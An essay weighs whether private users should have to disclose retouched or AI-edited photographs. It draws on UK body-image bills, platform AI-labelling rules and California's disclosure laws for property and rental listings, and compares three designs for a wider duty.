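People don't have to disclose that they wore concealer or waited for the evening sun before taking a photograph. Either can change how a face looks more than a light smoothing filter does, so it seems arbitrary to require disclosure only for changes made after the photograph is taken.

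One reply is that make-up changes the face itself. Anyone who passed the woman on the street that day would also have seen the pimple covered. She can wear the same make-up to dinner with someone who saw the picture, but her jaw won't be as narrow as it was in the picture. This reply distinguishes retouching from make-up, but not from the effects of light and lenses. A phone held at arm's length makes a nose look larger than it does from across a table, so someone who shrinks hers slightly in an app may be making the selfie more accurate.

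It would be odd to require disclosure of an edit that concealer or foundation could match, such as removing a pimple or lightly smoothing skin. Reshaping a jaw or waist is harder to excuse, but disclosure should still depend on whether the edit matters to the person looking. In a speech printed in Parallel Parliament's *Digitally Altered Body Images* (2022), the British MP Luke Evans described a Dove advertisement that starts with a picture of someone apparently in her late teens or early twenties. The film then runs backwards through the edits and make-up until it shows a girl of 13 or 14. A stranger who misjudged her age from the edited picture could make a serious mistake, but a friend who sees her at school every day wouldn't be misled.

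Some of the harm also falls on the person who makes the edit. The youth campaigner Mia Lerner told NPR that experimenting with beauty filters had contributed to her eating disorder. She had tried to fix her nose with AI and preferred the result, but was "still living with this nose that I see in the mirror". She already knew about every edit, so disclosing them to others would have given her no new information. Lerner welcomes Meta's agreement to block some filters for minors, and blocking them is a better remedy for this kind of harm than a label.

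### The UK's body-image bill

Evans, a family doctor and Conservative MP, twice introduced a bill to require labels. The first, UK Parliament's *Digitally Altered Body Images Bill* (2021), would have required advertisers, broadcasters and publishers to display a logo on any picture of a body or body part whose proportions someone had digitally altered. Under that wording, the jeweller's paid post would have needed the logo for the changes to the woman's jaw and waist, but not for the smoothing of her skin. Evans planned to let the Advertising Standards Authority define "edited" and "commercial purpose".

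The second bill, introduced in January 2022, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, the law firm Osborne Clarke reported. The British government had not settled on labels even for AI content by March 2026, when a minister said it was still exploring whether technical solutions were feasible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Evans told MPs that he had no wish to stop people from touching up their wedding photos, and that his targets were people with far-reaching influence and commercial intent. In case critics called his bill the work of a nanny state, he added that it banned nothing and supplied information that a market needs. That argument doesn't justify making private users disclose retouching, because friends who look at their portraits aren't buying anything.

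His defence of labels is also hard to extend to private users. He said the evidence against them was thin and the scale of the problem justified precaution. The Mental Health Foundation shared his concern about image editing, but warned that little research showed labelling would solve the problem. By then most experiments had found that labels did not benefit body image. Labels may also make some viewers feel worse, so precaution is a poor argument for them.

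Evans's better argument was that a logo would discourage companies from altering bodies, and he hoped never to see one. A similar rule might also deter private users, but then a woman would have to give up an edit to her own picture for the sake of friends who already know what she looks like.

Disclosure is better at correcting factual mistakes, provided it is specific. Melcher argues that viewers should know how much a picture was edited, where and how, so they can judge the intent behind it.

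Even specific notices may stop working if there are too many of them. EuroCommerce, the retail and wholesale trade association, warned in a letter about the EU's draft guidelines, *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), that excessive labelling could cause "disclosure fatigue". The letter gives no data, and EuroCommerce has an interest in the outcome because its members would have to label their own product pictures. The worry is still plausible, and a duty on everyone who posts a selfie would produce far more labels than a duty on shops.

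### Making users responsible

Meta's December rule shows that a platform can make ordinary users disclose AI content without courts or fines. A Facebook user whose unlabelled post has lost reach can regain it by adding the label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). But Meta exempts beauty filters, so it has chosen not to require disclosure of this retouching, although it is one of the companies best placed to do so.

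A disclosure rule depends on users telling the truth. Instagram acknowledges that some creators don't disclose their use of AI and that its systems can't detect every AI post (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). KBY Technologies points out that the people most likely to fool viewers are the least likely to add a label. If only honest users obeyed a retouching rule, viewers might trust dishonest users' unlabelled photos more.

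A fair duty to disclose would have to be clear enough for a teenager to follow. The states must tell Meta which filters to block for minors, and the civil-liberties lawyer David Greene suggested to NPR that they may disagree even about eyebrow lifting. It would therefore be unreasonable to penalise a 16-year-old for guessing wrong about which edits to disclose.

An editing app could remove much of this uncertainty by suggesting a notice, based on the tools the user ran, when she exports the picture. She also shouldn't be responsible for what others do to the picture afterwards. The California realtors made this point about listings, which other websites copy and sometimes manipulate without the agent's knowledge. A private user has even less control over a friend who crops the notice off her portrait.

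### Scars, disabilities and trivial edits

Suppose the mark the woman removed from her cheek was a scar from an attack. An "edited" label would invite her friends to ask what she had changed, and a "scar removed" label would tell them. If she had covered the scar with make-up, she would owe nobody an explanation. Someone who edits a feeding tube or a facial difference out of a picture has the same problem. A transgender woman who softens her jaw may consider the result a truer picture of herself, and a notice about the edit could reveal to strangers that she is transgender.

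A notice precise enough to correct a viewer's mistake will often also expose the person in the picture. A broad label such as "face changed" might give less away, but in McGill University's experiment, students expected women whose portraits were labeled "edited" to be worse friends. Supporters of disclosure could argue that viewers would eventually infer little from such labels if a large share of portraits carried them, but nobody knows whether the penalty would fade.

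A US law requiring private people to disclose AI retouching would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Courts let governments require factual notices in advertising much more readily than in private speech.

Labelling edits would take private users little time. By Lightricks' figures, users of Facetune and its two sister apps each export about four files a month, so at ten seconds per file, each would spend about 40 seconds a month declaring edits. It is harder to decide whether a whitened tooth or a straightened collar counts, and to accept the suspicion that follows if it does. EuroCommerce and the realtors both wanted to exclude minor edits. Their members had money at stake, but a private user has an even stronger case for an exemption, because her viewers usually lose less when she misjudges what to declare.

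### Five pictures and the people who rely on them

| Picture | Who relies on it | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie sent to friends | People who know her face | Almost nothing |
| Influencer's unpaid public post | Followers who compare themselves with her | Self-esteem, and perhaps money later |
| Dating profile | A stranger deciding whether to meet her | An evening, a train fare and some trust |
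| Property listing | A buyer or renter | A wasted trip, a deposit or a large part of their savings |
| Identity photograph | An official, or software that compares faces | Security, if the wrong person gets through |

The selfie fails an early part of the test because her friends can see her actual waist in person. They might still envy the picture, but a notice is unlikely to reduce that envy.

**The influencer's post** is a closer case. She may have a million followers who don't know her, and an unpaid picture helps build the audience that a brand will later pay to reach. Evans's concern about far-reaching influence would include her, though his bill targeted people who make money from the edited picture. The duty could depend on the number of followers instead of payment. But the risk to her followers is mainly to their self-esteem, which labels have mostly failed to protect. If she sells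 a fitness plan and offers her waist as proof that it works, the post is an advertisement and the existing rules on misleading claims should apply.

Dating profiles are the best private case for disclosure, because a stranger relies on the picture to make a decision and cannot otherwise check it before meeting. A notice naming the edit would help, but it would also reveal a scar or a disability to hundreds of people, most of whom the user will never meet, and the first date would reveal a slimmed waist without one. Lying about who is in the picture is much more dangerous, and some dating apps already guard against it by comparing a live selfie with the profile photographs. That check is private, but it has to recognise a face in different light and at different angles, so it will probably accept a slightly narrower jaw. A dating app could set a stricter standard in its own rules, as a newspaper's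 picture desk does, without anyone publishing the original.

Identity photographs need a ban on retouching rather than a disclosure rule. A border officer has to compare the traveller's face with the photograph, and a note saying that she had altered her jaw in it would not help. A photograph that blends two people's faces could even let both of them use one passport. Passport offices therefore commonly refuse altered photographs.

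### California's rule for property pictures

Since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 10140.8* (2026), California has required estate agents to disclose digitally altered pictures in advertisements for property they are selling. The statute, which AGORA's *California AB 723* (2025) reproduces, requires a reasonably conspicuous notice on or beside the picture, with a link, web address or QR code that leads to the original. On websites that the agent controls, the posting must also include the original or link to it.

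The rule covers ordinary software as well as AI. An agent must disclose adding, removing or changing elements such as furniture, flooring and paint, or things outside the property such as utility poles, neighbouring buildings and the view from a window. Changes to lighting, colour, sharpness, angle and cropping are exempt. So are other common adjustments, as long as they "do not change the representation of the real property".

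The realtors had wanted no liability for minor changes that did not affect a property's condition or functionality. The July 2025 draft exempted common adjustments that did not change the property's "condition". The final law replaced "condition" with "representation", a broader term. Deleting a power line from a photograph doesn't change the condition of the house, but a buyer would want to know about the line.

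CalMatters' *AB 2025* (2026) shows that California passed a similar law for rentals in September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for an ordinary bill passed this year. The law applies to any "person" who advertises a rental, so a private user letting out her own flat will have to disclose that she edited a crack out of the wall. No opponent had registered when a committee examined the bill in April.

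*AB 2025 (Pellerin)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the reasons for the law. Los Angeles County averages 14 applicants per listing, and renters in a hurry may commit to a home they haven't visited. The artist DeAnn Wiley noticed that AI tools meant to furnish rooms in listing photographs were also cleaning up the walls, paint and windows. She thought rental apps, not renters, should deal with the problem. A bill in the Australian state of New South Wales penalises undisclosed changes that would "mislead or deceive" a renter, rather than listing edits as California does.

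California's new rental law is weaker against private landlords than against agents. An agent who wilfully breaks the state's real estate law risks a fine of up to $10,000, six months in jail or both. The new law sets no penalty of its own for unlicensed landlords and leaves the existing rules on misleading advertising in place.

Applied literally to the woman's portrait, California's test would exempt the brightening and probably cover the other edits, though it is unclear whether it would cover the skin smoothing. The main difficulty is the required link to the original, which would show viewers what she had changed. That could humiliate her, whereas a photograph of old kitchen cupboards would not humiliate anyone. Home buyers also have a great deal of money at stake, unlike her friends.

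For photographs of people, sharing the unedited original makes more sense when someone's body is shown as evidence to sell something. A cosmetic clinic that posts a photograph of a patient's new nose could reasonably be required to link to the unedited file, if the patient agrees. A dating app could let two people exchange originals once they have arranged to meet. Both arrangements would depend on the consent of the person pictured, but a general duty on private users to disclose would take away that choice.

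### Three designs for a wider duty

A wider rule could require a visible label on every retouched picture, a mark in the file that anyone can read on request, or disclosure only when money, news or a transaction is involved.

| Picture | Visible label on everything | Mark readable on request | Duty tied to money, news or a transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie sent to friends | Tells them little and may embarrass her | Available if a friend checks | No duty |
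| Influencer's unpaid post | Followers see it | Few followers would check | Missed unless the post promotes something |
| Dating profile | Warns a stranger but may expose her | Useful to a suspicious match | Missed |
| Property listing | Warns the buyer but doesn't show the original | Useful to a buyer who checks | Covered, and can include the original |
| Identity photograph | No substitute for a ban | Could help an official find an edit | No substitute for a ban |

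**A universal label** would reach the most viewers but would hide the difference between a pimple and a waist. Suppose that 60 of every 100 portraits have some edit and that five of those have a reshaped body. Without labels, a viewer who knew these figures would give any portrait a 5% chance of showing a reshaped body. If all 60 carried the same label, the chance for a labelled portrait would be

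$$\frac{5}{60} \approx 8\%$$

so 60 people would have to accept a notice that barely changed the viewer's estimate. An exemption for trivial edits would make the label more informative, but each user would then have to judge her own picture. The label would also miss the edits that people chose not to declare.

A disclosure mark that viewers can read on request would let a woman retouch her portrait without a visible notice on her face. It could also hold enough detail to distinguish removing a pimple from narrowing a waist. But it wouldn't inform viewers who never think to check, probably most of them, or cover edits made in apps that don't add marks. It also isn't fully private, because a curious colleague could check every portrait she had ever posted. A record of "body shape changed" is therefore safer than one that identifies a scar.

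The duty tied to money, news or a transaction is the easiest to justify, because somebody relies on the picture and somebody else, such as an advertiser, an editor or a landlord, can answer for it. It would not cover unpaid influencers or dating profiles. It would also start too late for some pictures. If the woman stands for parliament ten years from now, a newspaper may want to print her portrait, and by then nobody may remember what she changed. A mark added when she edited it would help the newspaper without requiring her to tell her friends about the edit, so the duty and the mark work better together than alone.

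Any of the three would also have to cover fully AI-generated pictures, or a user could avoid the rule by generating a new picture of herself instead of editing an old one. Kelly Frasier, who co-wrote a study of social media and adolescents' body image, told NPR that filters will probably be obsolete within a few years because teenagers will be able to create entire fake worlds around themselves. California's rental law already requires the notice on fully AI-generated pictures, and waives the requirement for an original if no camera or other capture device made one.
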